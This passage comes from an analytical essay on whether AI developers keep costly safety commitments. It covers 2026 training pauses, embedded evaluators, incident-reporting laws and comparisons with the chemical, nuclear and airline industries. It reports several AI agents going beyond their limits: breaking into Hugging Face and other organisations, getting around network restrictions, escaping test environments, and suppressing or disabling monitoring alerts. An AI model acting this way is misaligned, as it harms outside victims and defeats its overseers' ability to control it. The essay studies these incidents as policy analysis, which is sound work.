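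The timing fits the erosion view. Anthropic says it met its earlier requirements at reasonable cost, and it gave up the pledge when it expected later requirements to be much harder to meet. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reports that many close observers regard this as a broken commitment, and that some now distrust safety pledges from every AI company. A broken pledge can therefore reduce what rivals gain from making pledges, even if they have kept their own, because the public has less reason to believe them.

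Anthropic also required itself to publish reports on its models' risks every three to six months and, in some circumstances, to submit them to outside reviewers. These reports take staff time and may embarrass the company, but they don't require it to fall behind its competitors.

### Pauses and a withheld release

Later in 2026, both companies held back work that they could have continued. In the table, pretraining is the stage of training in which a model learns from a huge body of data, and reinforcement learning is the stage in which it practises tasks and receives rewards for good results.

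| When | What the company held back | For how long | Main reason it gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer | OpenAI: reinforcement learning on models it planned to release | Two weeks | Its agents' attack on Hugging Face, and signs that a new model was a highly capable hacker |
| Summer | OpenAI: its largest planned run of reinforcement learning | Still on hold on 18 August | It wanted more evidence of safe behaviour |
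| September | OpenAI: training and evaluation of its most capable models | 11 days | A model in training had got around network restrictions |
| September | OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Until it met OpenAI's safety standards | The risk of unauthorised behaviour |
| November | Anthropic: pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | Better security and alignment |

OpenAI says in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its new security standards caused "great cost and delays" to its research. Some of the burden continues after a pause ends, because OpenAI now monitors its models for unauthorised access, data theft and attempts to defeat safeguards. It estimates that this monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored.

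These precautions benefit outsiders, since a model that escapes its test environment may attack someone else. They also benefit OpenAI, because such a model can damage the company's systems and reputation. The free-rider argument therefore applies only to the part of the pause's value that goes to outsiders.

The attack on Hugging Face best explains the summer pause. OpenAI named it as a reason and stopped some of its research immediately afterwards. An earlier promise also had some effect. OpenAI's 2025 framework already required safeguards during development for models with "Critical" capabilities, which create a meaningful risk of a new kind of severe harm. On 7 August, OpenAI decided that its Astra model might reach this level in hacking, and it extended its monitoring to all use of Astra with tools. It confirmed the rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra*. OpenAI had kept a written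 commitment when this was expensive, although it decides for itself which models are Critical.

The September halt followed another incident. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report, the halt lasted 11 days, and OpenAI has since built a system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. OpenAI can now carry out a halt faster, but it still has to decide to stop and accept the delay.

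KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI decided on 28 September to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, and that its own researchers had raised concerns. OpenAI gave up the sales it would have made in the meantime and has not published an estimate of the loss. Customers as well as strangers stood to benefit, since an agent that exceeds its instructions can damage its own user's files. Competition gave OpenAI a reason to release the model, so the model's behaviour and the summer's incidents explain the decision better. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the company's new safety requirements slow its releases more generally.

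Amodei announced Anthropic's six-week delay in training its latest model in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, he said that no specific incident had prompted the decision. He called six weeks substantial because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company with a three-month lead would give up half of it. Anthropic's policy did not require the delay, but Anthropic (2026) had clarified in April that it remained free to pause whenever it thought a pause appropriate. One purpose of the delay was to protect the new model's weights from theft, which benefits the public and also protects Anthropic's investment.

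Conviction is the most natural explanation, but there are others. Amodei wants laws that would slow down Anthropic's rivals too, and his case for them is more credible if Anthropic has already slowed down.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had recently estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, an improvement that used to take 12 months would take six. A six-week delay would stretch that to about seven and a half months, which is still much faster than before.

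Nothing shows that either company copied the other's pause. Both had suffered embarrassing incidents, which could have led them to similar decisions independently. Google seems to have kept releasing models. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile commentary on Amodei's essay, says that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. It also says that Anthropic is holding back general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. (Google's releases do not prove that it skipped any safeguards.)

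According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI says its pause put it at a competitive disadvantage and that it had to make the decision without knowing whether other companies applied comparable standards. Companies can hardly reward one another's restraint when they cannot tell which of them are exercising it.

### Did the market reward caution?

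Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the delay. His essay also said that Anthropic was replacing outside software with its own programs, and that Claude had sped up this work. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that this passage attracted attention and that shares in the software companies Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell during the day. Investors may have been responding to signs that Claude could take business from those companies, rather than to Anthropic's caution.

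Anthropic's longer-term success is just as hard to interpret. The company has a reputation for caution, and in November 2026 it raised $81 billion in the largest stock market debut on record. But many customers use Claude for programming, and the company's revenue might have grown at least as fast under looser policies. A fair test would compare customers' demand for the same model under strict and loose policies. Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. If he is right, some of its growth came despite its safety decisions.

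Claude rose to the top of Apple's App Store download chart within days of the dispute with the Defense Department, and no new model release is an obvious alternative explanation. This is better evidence that customers can reward a refusal. However, the app is free to download. Anthropic also lost the department as a customer, and the chart does not show whether the new users were worth more than the department.

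### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Anthropic committed to accepting embedded evaluators, outsiders who get access similar to an employee's so they can check a company's safety practices themselves. OpenAI said it would match the commitment. Evaluators take up staff time, may see trade secrets and can reach unwelcome conclusions. METR based its estimate of Anthropic's accelerating pace on a review in which the company let researchers examine internal data and interview staff. The estimate appeared weeks before Amodei repeated his call for a slowdown.

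The public benefits if evaluators find dangers that a company has missed or hidden. Rivals also benefit, because they can learn whether a competitor is keeping its promises before they decide whether to keep their own. Anthropic benefits if outside confirmation makes customers and lawmakers trust it more. After the summer's incidents, both companies had reason to compete for that trust, which probably motivated them along with conviction.

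OpenAI responded quickly, in a clear case of one company promising to copy another's safety practice. But promising to admit evaluators is much easier than admitting them, and the evaluators' value depends on what they can see and publish. One possible standard is Anthropic's policy for reviewers of its risk reports, who must protect confidential information but may otherwise publish their concerns, including those about Anthropic's conduct. A company could announce a similar programme while giving its evaluators far less freedom.

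Unlike a pause, admitting evaluators also doesn't let a company's rivals catch up. This may explain why other companies copied safety frameworks, bioweapons filters and the promise to admit evaluators, while none clearly copied the pauses.

### What makes a promise binding

Anthropic could remove its pause pledge because it controlled the policy. Its board has to approve changes in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, but nobody else has to agree. The company may publish a new version the day it takes effect, so people who relied on the old promise may get no warning.

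The White House accord that leading AI companies signed in September 2026 is voluntary too. A company that ignored it might suffer politically but would not break the law. Illinois's audit law makes outside checks a legal duty, so a company cannot drop them when a rival is gaining on it. But if an auditor checks only whether a company follows its own policy, a company with a weak policy can pass easily. For an audit to preserve a costly safety feature, someone other than the company has to decide that the feature is necessary.

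Transparency laws leave a similar gap. In May 2026, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework that explains how its practices fit the rules in California and the EU, and says that some of its internal practices go beyond what the law requires (OpenAI, 2026). Competition can still weaken those extra practices, even where the company must continue to publish a framework.

Amodei now says that self-regulation is not enough, because a single company that fails to comply could endanger the public. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that he wants compulsory rules like those for aircraft and medicines. Under his proposals, authorities could block the training or release of a model whose safeguards did not match its capabilities, and companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successor. Anthropic is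 testing a 14-day wait of its own, but Amodei describes its voluntary steps as experiments and does not promise to make them permanent. The difference between the two waits gives a rough idea of how much more restraint a company may accept if its rivals must accept it too.

OpenAI published a proposal for common standards hours after Amodei's essay appeared. It wants companies to prove they have adequate safeguards before a model passes a set level of capability. It would measure capability partly by perplexity, which indicates how well a model predicts text. InfoCom reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that these scores are hard to compare between companies and miss the gains a model makes by reasoning step by step. Outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's published scores because the company calculated them with internal code, and a legal limit based on scores that only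 the company can check would be little stronger than a voluntary promise.

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects that Amodei's plan relies on trustworthy regulators but includes little about how to control them. He also expects large companies to write the rules and use them to keep out competitors. That danger is real, because in the earlier example of refusals, a law that bound both developers also won customers for the one with the better product. Lawmakers would have to judge each rule by whom it protects and whom it keeps out of the market.

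## Who reports AI incidents, and why

Regulators can only act on failures they know about, and when an AI model misbehaves inside a company, the company may be the only one that knows. During 2026 several AI companies disclosed that their agents had broken into other organisations' computers, some only after a victim or a newspaper had reported it. Reporting incidents is a costly safety feature because the reporting company takes the blame, while everyone else can learn from its mistake.

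### Why reporting is harder than refusing

When a model refuses a request, its developer loses some goodwill but admits no fault. At worst, the user thinks the model is overcautious. A developer that reports an incident tells customers, journalists and prosecutors that its own product or staff failed, and gives them the details.

Rivals also get the lessons in a report for free. Suppose a company spends $2 million finding out why an agent escaped from a test, and its published explanation saves five rivals $1 million each. The company gets none of that $5 million, and it has helped its competitors catch up.

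Reporting an incident has some benefits for the company itself. It can give its own account first, and it may persuade customers that it has nothing to hide. When OpenAI accepted responsibility for the attack on Hugging Face, it said it was sharing its findings to help defenders, according to Geo News' *OpenAI and Hugging Face team up to fix security flaw* (2026). But a reputation for openness helps a company only if customers see a long list of incidents as a sign of care, and they may just as easily see it as a sign of danger.

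### Two companies with the same number of incidents

Suppose companies A and B each have 100 incidents in a year. Company A monitors its models closely and publishes most of what it finds, and company B does neither.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| True number of incidents | 100 | 100 |
| Share the company detects | 80% | 20% |
| Incidents detected | 80 | 20 |
| Share of those it publishes | 75% | 25% |
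| Incidents published | 60 | 5 |

Company A appears 12 times as dangerous as company B, although they are equally dangerous. The comparison can stay misleading even after A becomes safer. If each detected incident lets a company prevent one the following year, A will have 20 incidents in the second year and B will have 80. If neither company's rates of detection and publication change, A will publish 12 incidents and B will publish four. A will then appear three times as dangerous as B, although it has a quarter as many incidents.

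Outsiders also cannot tell from A's falling count whether its models have improved or its monitoring has got worse. They would need to know what share of incidents each company detects, which an auditor could estimate by staging incidents. If A's monitoring caught 40 out of 50 staged escapes, its detection rate would be about 80%, and a customer could adjust A's published count accordingly.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the company had published far fewer incidents than it had detected. The complaint says that OpenAI had publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of its agents but had admitted to investigators that there were more than 80, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. If so, the company had published at most a third of the cases it knew about. No court has tested these allegations, and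 losing control of an agent does not always mean that the agent attacked someone.

Nobody outside OpenAI knows what share of incidents it detects. If it caught 80% of them, the 80 known cases would imply a total of about 100, and if it caught 20%, the total would be about 400. No other leading developer has published a comparable count, so one cannot conclude from the 80 known cases that OpenAI is less careful than its rivals.

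### How the 2026 incidents became public

In the best-known case, the victim reported the incident before the developer did. OpenAI's agents were active against Hugging Face between 9 and 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models were responsible. In a longer report in August, it acknowledged that an internal team had noticed models under test reaching the open internet in late May. Metz and Stone, in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, quote the company's admission that "some early signals" could have led it to respond earlier.

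The legal consequences began within weeks. On 4 August a group of state attorneys general sent OpenAI a letter, published by the Iowa Attorney General (2026), which criticised the company for failing to confirm that its test environment was isolated. They called on it to stop the kind of testing that had led to the breach until it could show that such tests were safe, and to protect employees who reported harmful conduct, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Alabama issued a subpoena later that month. California opened an investigation in September, issued its own subpoena soon afterwards and then sued. (OpenAI had also paused some of its training in the meantime.)

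Anthropic was the first to disclose its own incidents. On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's announcement, it said its models had breached three organisations during tests dating back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. In September it disclosed a fourth incident, according to Reuters. That month California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said his office was examining both Anthropic and OpenAI, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. California's lawsuit in November named only OpenAI.

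Meta disclosed in August that its AI had also broken into a system. Google confirmed an incident only after a newspaper reported it.

In late September OpenAI disclosed further cases, in which its agents had interacted in unexpected ways with websites of the US Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau. CBS News reports in *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* that OpenAI found these cases in a review of the models' behaviour and had notified the organisations affected. However, OpenAI was slow to tell the Australian government about access to a portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Such a delay matters even if the company eventually publishes everything, because an organisation that does not know about an intrusion cannot check what it has lost or warn the people whose records it holds.

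### Imitation, fear or duty?

Several companies disclosed incidents within a few weeks of one another, which looks like imitation. Once OpenAI had admitted to a serious incident, a rival could do the same without looking like the only company with a problem. The Hugging Face attack may also have led other developers to search their own records. Anthropic's earliest cases dated from April but became public only at the end of July, which fits either explanation.

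Fear of exposure explains the sequence at least as well. Hugging Face had shown that a victim could detect an AI agent, investigate it and publish the results. After that, a company whose agents had entered someone else's system had to assume that the victim might disclose the incident first. Most of the incidents that became public that summer involved an outside victim, as this explanation predicts.

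OpenAI behaved differently after an earlier breach that exposed no customer data. A hacker got into an internal forum where employees discussed the company's technology. SweClockers' *Open AI hackat*, a Swedish summary of a New York Times report, says that the company told its staff and board but not the public or the FBI, and that the breach stayed secret for more than a year. The intruder was a person, not an AI model, but OpenAI had the same choice about whether to disclose the breach.

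In October 2026 OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Fear of what a victim might say doesn't explain this later disclosure as well, because no outsider seems to have been in a position to reveal the problem. But California had already served its subpoena, so OpenAI may have expected the information to come out anyway.

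Legal duty is the weakest explanation for the first disclosures. California already had a law on reporting AI incidents, but the state said the Hugging Face attack did not meet the law's threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The EU also had reporting rules, but these require companies to inform officials, which would not by itself explain a public announcement.

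This evidence can't show how often companies disclose incidents, because it leaves out any incident that a company found and successfully hid. A run of disclosures in one summer could come from an industry that reports nearly everything or from one that reports only what it expects others to find out.

The lawsuit may also change what companies disclose next. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) notes that the complaint draws partly on OpenAI's own disclosures. A rival's lawyers could conclude that anything their company publishes about its failures may later be used in a complaint against it. They could also conclude that hiding failures is worse, because California accuses OpenAI of misleading the public, obstructing the investigation and discouraging employees from speaking up about safety. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major AI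 company has identified. If a court penalised OpenAI mainly for the number of incidents it had found, other companies would have a reason to look less hard for their own, but a penalty for concealing incidents would have the opposite effect.

### What the laws require

California's law is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires them to report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

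- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or theft or alteration of them, that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

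The first three cover only incidents that have already done serious harm. The fourth can apply before anyone is hurt, but it excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it. The duty to report may therefore not have covered many of the 80 incidents in California's complaint. An agent that breaks into another company and steals data may not have physically hurt anyone, and a developer can dispute that the episode revealed a greater risk of catastrophe.

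New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, and the EU has rules for general-purpose AI models that pose a "systemic risk" (broadly, the most capable ones). The table compares the rules in California, New York and the EU.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | Duty since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
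| What companies must report | Critical safety incidents | Safety incidents, in a framework similar to California's | Serious incidents, such as deaths, serious harm to health or property, and major disruption of critical infrastructure |
| To whom | The state's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
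| Deadline | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours after the company determines that an incident has occurred | "Without undue delay" |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The EU's voluntary code of practice adds deadlines for the first report. Companies that sign it have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. It is less clear how the EU rules apply to unreleased research models, the kind that carried out most of the Hugging Face attack.

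California keeps the reports largely confidential. The public cannot obtain them through records requests, and CalMatters (2025) reports that even the versions shared with legislators and the governor may leave out anything companies call trade secrets. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised and combined information on the incidents each year. EU officials must also protect confidential business information they receive.

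Employees can also report incidents. SB 53 bars developers from punishing certain employees who tell the attorney general, federal authorities or the right people inside the company about a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. But late amendments narrowed who qualifies for protection, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). An employee who knows about a smaller incident may be unsure whether the law protects them.

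Enforcement of these duties has barely begun. New York's law is not yet in force, and the EU could not fine developers of general-purpose models until August 2026. California's case against OpenAI relies on the state's older Unfair Competition Law and a public nuisance claim (Lecher, 2026, *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack*; IBTimes UK). The state is seeking $2,500 from each of two defendants for every violation. If each of the 80 incidents counted as one violation, the penalties would total $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. But a court could count violations differently, and the state also wants the company to give up any profits from the allegedly unlawful practices.

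*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, presents SB 53 as a way of gathering evidence for later laws. Companies choose their own safety practices and disclose what they find, and government bodies check their claims. According to the report, California still needs to ensure it gets enough information about serious incidents. The high reporting threshold makes that difficult because it can exclude near misses, which can reveal a weakness before it kills anyone. Aviation authorities collect reports of near misses for this reason.

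### What a duty does to the price of silence

A company that finds an incident can compare the cost of reporting it with the risk of hiding it. Suppose reporting would cost the company $10 million in lost customers and legal fees. If it stayed silent and someone exposed the incident, it would lose $30 million, because it would look dishonest as well as careless. Silence is then cheaper on average if the chance of exposure is below one third.

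A legal duty to report adds a fine to the harm a company suffers if a hidden incident is exposed, while confidentiality reduces the harm it suffers from reporting one. The table shows how each affects the company's choice to report, assuming that regulators always fine a company caught hiding an incident.

| Rule | Cost of reporting | Cost if exposed | Silence is cheaper when the chance of exposure is below |
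|---|---|---|---|
| No duty | $10 million | $30 million | 33% |
| Duty with a $1 million fine | $10 million | $31 million | 32% |
| Duty with a $1 million fine and confidential reports | $2 million | $31 million | 6% |
| Duty with a $600 million fine | $10 million | $630 million | 2% |

In this example California's maximum penalty for one violation changes very little, since $1 million is small compared with the damage to the company's reputation. A fine of $600 million, which is 3% of turnover for a company with annual sales of $20 billion, changes almost everything. Confidentiality also has a large effect, even with the small fine. (The costs are invented, and a company that values its standing with regulators may report more readily than this suggests.)

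However, if reports are confidential and only officials read them, rivals cannot learn from them and customers cannot use them to compare companies. California's combined annual report should pass on some of the lessons without identifying the companies that made the mistakes. That would keep one company from looking worse than another, but it would also prevent customers from rewarding a company that had really become safer.

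### A duty to report is not a duty to look

California's reporting deadline starts when a developer discovers an incident, so a strict reporting law can discourage companies from monitoring for incidents. Suppose better monitoring would reveal 20 more reportable incidents a year. Without a duty to report, the company could fix them quietly. If it had to report them, and each report cost it $10 million, it would spend $200 million a year on top of the cost of monitoring. Confidential reports at $2 million each would reduce this to $40 million.

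Companies still have their own reasons to look for incidents. California alleges that some of OpenAI's agents compromised OpenAI's own systems and gained administrator-level access to critical ones. Any company would want to know about that. The incentive is weaker when an agent affects only people outside the company, and monitoring is expensive, as OpenAI has found.

More monitoring seems to have helped OpenAI notice problems sooner. The letter from the attorneys general cites a Reuters report that the company did not notice the July attack for about a week. When another agent escaped during training on 20 September, OpenAI detected it within minutes, according to California's complaint, but nobody stopped the training run for another two hours. Two cases cannot establish a trend, and the July attack was much larger.

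In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 by requiring developers to monitor for serious incidents during training and testing (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). Such a rule would stop developers from avoiding reports by not looking for incidents. It would also make OpenAI's rivals pay for monitoring that OpenAI already does.

Someone would still have to check that the monitoring works. California's governor vetoed an earlier, broader bill, SB 1047, which originally included third-party audits. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) reports that Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, left the audits out of SB 53 but has predicted that they could return under the next governor. Auditors who staged incidents, as in the two-company example, could measure how many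 a developer missed.

### What voluntary databases miss

Researchers and volunteers have tried to build public records of AI incidents without waiting for companies to report them. The best known, the AI Incident Database, accepts submissions from anyone and relies heavily on news reports. Stanford's *AI Index Report 2025* counted 233 incidents in the database for 2024, 56% more than in 2023. The rise could mean that AI caused more harm, that journalists paid more attention, or both.

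A database based on news reports misses incidents that companies don't disclose. By California's count, OpenAI alone knew of more than 50 losses of control that it had not made public. The database uses a broader definition of an incident and covers the whole world, so the numbers are not directly comparable, but they suggest that a large share of incidents during development are never publicly listed.

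Even incidents that become public are hard to count. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues reviewed more than 750 entries in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024), and found that some patterns of incidents are inherently ambiguous and that uncertainty in the reports is unavoidable. For example, hundreds of agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, so an editor could reasonably record it as one incident or many.

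Statisticians can sometimes estimate how many incidents are missing from two databases by measuring how much the databases overlap, a method ecologists use to count animals. Suppose one database contains 200 incidents, another contains 150, and 60 appear in both. The second database then contains 30% of the incidents in the first (60 of 200). If it also contains 30% of all incidents, the true total is 150 / 0.3, or 500, and the two databases together contain 290 of them.

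The method assumes that incidents enter the two lists independently. Databases compiled from the same newspapers overlap more than independent lists would, which makes the estimate too low. An incident that a company has hidden cannot appear in either database. Confidential reports to California or the EU could provide a more independent list, because companies and their employees see failures that journalists do not. But researchers could make the comparison only if officials gave them access to individual reports, and California's current threshold would exclude most of the smaller failures.

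## What happened to collective safety in older industries

Chemical manufacturers, nuclear power companies and airlines learned long before AI developers that one company's accident can damage all the others. Each industry built a collective system for preventing accidents or learning from them. The results differed widely, even though all three industries had strong reasons to look safe.

### A chemical safety code without penalties

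In 1984 gas escaped from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. The disaster hurt the reputation of the whole chemical industry. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, and industry polls found that only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished one company from another. A careful company could therefore do little to protect its own reputation. In 1989 the industry's US trade association, now the American Chemistry Council, created Responsible Care, a set of environmental and safety codes that every member had to adopt.

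The codes contained more than 100 management practices but no limits on pollution. A company had to keep reducing its waste, for example, but it chose its own target and could in principle comply by using less office paper. Companies assessed their own progress each year. The association could expel members that persistently ignored the codes, but it never did so in the programme's first decade, and a board member described its approach as gentle with no force behind it.

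*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether the programme had reduced pollution. It followed 3,606 US facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996, using the reports of toxic emissions that facilities must file with the government. Between 130 and 160 of the firms were members, and they owned about a third of the facilities.

King and Lenox weighted each of 246 chemicals by its toxicity, which they based on the smallest spill a company must report as an emergency. That threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol. They then compared each facility's weighted total with the total expected for a facility of its size in the same branch of the industry.

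Members polluted more than comparable non-members when the programme began, and they improved no faster afterwards. In the simpler analyses they improved more slowly, but this difference was not statistically significant once King and Lenox adjusted for lasting differences between firms. The study is therefore better evidence that the programme failed to help than that it did harm. The industry's total weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period. Lenox credited the industry's progress mainly to public pressure and more efficient production, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

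King and Lenox suspect free riding. A careless firm could join, benefit from the programme's good name and change very little, because outsiders could not tell it from a careful member. They also point out that the association was protecting a shared reputation, which it could improve by changing public opinion instead of reducing pollution. Fishermen who share a fishery do not have that option, because public opinion does not change how many fish they can catch. An association of AI developers would resemble the chemical companies more than the fishermen.

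### Why accidents fell when pollution did not

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, studied 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001 and adjusted for firms' choice of whether to join. Members' plants produced 15.9% more toxicity-weighted pollution than comparable plants. But in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), the same researchers found that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69%. A different statistical method gave a smaller reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, which would still have saved $180 million a year.

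The private safety benefit is a natural explanation. An explosion wrecks a company's own equipment and injures its own workers, whereas most of the harm from pollution falls on other people. Members therefore had good reason to use what they learned about preventing explosions, even if nobody checked. Explosions are also harder to hide than emissions, so public pressure may have contributed. A voluntary code for AI developers might similarly spread methods for stopping agents from deleting customers' files, but do little to encourage refusals that protect strangers.

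The chemical industry eventually made the programme stricter. King says in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, an article for his business school, Tuck, that the industry responded to his and Lenox's research by replacing the programme's leaders, introducing outside verification and creating a way to discipline members. He thought the changes were working.

Studies of the years after outside certification became compulsory in 2005 are less encouraging. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members' plants with others from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect of certification on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents either.

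One possible reason is that a company could pass its audit by having the right procedures, however much it polluted. Quality Digest describes certification as a test of whether a company's management system met the programme's specifications. An audit of an AI developer that checked only its procedures would have the same weakness.

The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care* page says that participating companies have a worker safety rate three times better than the chemical industry overall. This does not show that the programme made them safer, since the companies that join differ from those that do not. The rate also covers only employees, whose injuries cost the company money, and not the people living nearby.

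### Nuclear companies that inspect one another

In March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania. That December, US nuclear companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to set standards and inspect their plants. They believed that an accident at any plant would threaten them all, which is why Rees titled his 1994 history of the institute *Hostages of Each Other*. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling wrote in 2011 that the reaction to Three Mile Island had kept the US nuclear industry from expanding for more than three decades.

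The commission studied INPO as a possible model for oil companies. At the time, 26 utilities ran 104 reactors at 66 sites, and INPO inspected each site every two years. A team of about 20 studied the site's data for two weeks, then spent two weeks there. Roughly a third of the team were permanent inspectors, and the rest were on loan from the industry, some just for that inspection. INPO matched the industry's salaries, so it could hire people who knew as much as those they inspected.

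Every year, INPO's president met the utilities' chief executives in private and told them the grade of every site, from 1 (best) to 5. An executive whose site received a 4 had to explain the grade at the meeting, and a 5 led to a shutdown. At a dinner with a larger audience, INPO congratulated only the sites with a 1. Executives whose sites had good grades often offered to lend staff to a struggling plant, because its failure could hurt them too.

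The industry's mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, also charged less to insure plants with better grades. It required each utility to belong to INPO or prove that it had equivalent oversight. No utility had ever left INPO, and one that did would probably have risked losing its insurance.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had the power to close a plant. In the 1980s INPO found serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, including employees asleep on the job, and was dissatisfied with the owner's response. The NRC ordered the plant to shut down. When the owner submitted a plan to restart it, a panel INPO convened condemned the plan, and several top executives lost their jobs.

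Insurance and the threat of closure mattered because fear of a shared disaster does not stop free riding. Suppose an accident would cost 26 equal-sized utilities $26 billion in total, and one of them could reduce the annual chance of an accident by 0.1 percentage points for $5 million a year. Not counting the loss of the utility's own plant, the reduction is worth $26 million a year to the industry but only $1 million to the utility that pays for it. The utility would save money by doing nothing, unless its insurer charged it at least $4 million a year more for a bad grade. In an industry of 1,500 equal-sized firms, each firm's share of the benefit would be about $17,000 a year, so the penalty would have to cover almost the entire cost.

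This helps explain why chemical companies, which also shared a reputation, achieved less. King and Lenox list the advantages nuclear power had: fewer companies, regulation that reduced economic competition between them, and the NRC's backing of INPO as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". The reduced competition limits what we can learn from nuclear power about market selection. Many utilities were regional monopolies that could pass the cost of safety on to their customers, so a careless rival had little chance of taking those customers.

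The industry's record did improve. By 2011 it had far fewer automatic emergency shutdowns, and its rate of radiation accidents was a sixth of what it had been in the 1980s. INPO's contribution is uncertain because the NRC and the insurers were inspecting the same plants. The oil spill commission concluded only that INPO "does appear to have helped".

Devanney, who writes a blog on nuclear power, argues that the large utilities control INPO and have little desire for new competitors, and that INPO pursues safety without considering the cost. Both criticisms could be true even if INPO prevents accidents.

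### How flying became safer

In the 1950s only 20% of Americans were willing to fly, and there were 14 or 15 major airline accidents a year. By 1991 there were about four or five a year, although airlines operated ten to twenty times as many flights as in 1955, according to the oil spill commission. Accidents per flight had therefore fallen by more than 95%.

Boudry and Friederich credit both competition and regulation. Airlines compete for passengers who care a great deal about safety, so a bad accident can ruin a company. Their example is Pan Am, whose security failures came to light after terrorists bombed one of its aircraft over Lockerbie in 1988. The legal settlements contributed to its bankruptcy. Manufacturers had a similar incentive, because Boeing could not sell many airliners if most people were afraid to fly.

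Regulators can inspect aircraft engines for passengers, who cannot do it themselves. In 1978 the Airline Deregulation Act began to remove US government control over fares and routes while leaving the safety rules in place. Competition increased and the accident rate kept falling. Stronger competition evidently does not have to destroy safety when the rules stay the same, but this case does not show what airlines would have done without them.

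Offshore oil allows a rough comparison between regions with different rules. Between 2004 and 2009, workers in US waters died at more than four times the rate of those in European waters, although many of the same companies operated in both. The oil spill commission blamed differences in regulation and safety culture. Working conditions may also have differed, but the companies' own commitment to safety cannot easily explain the gap.

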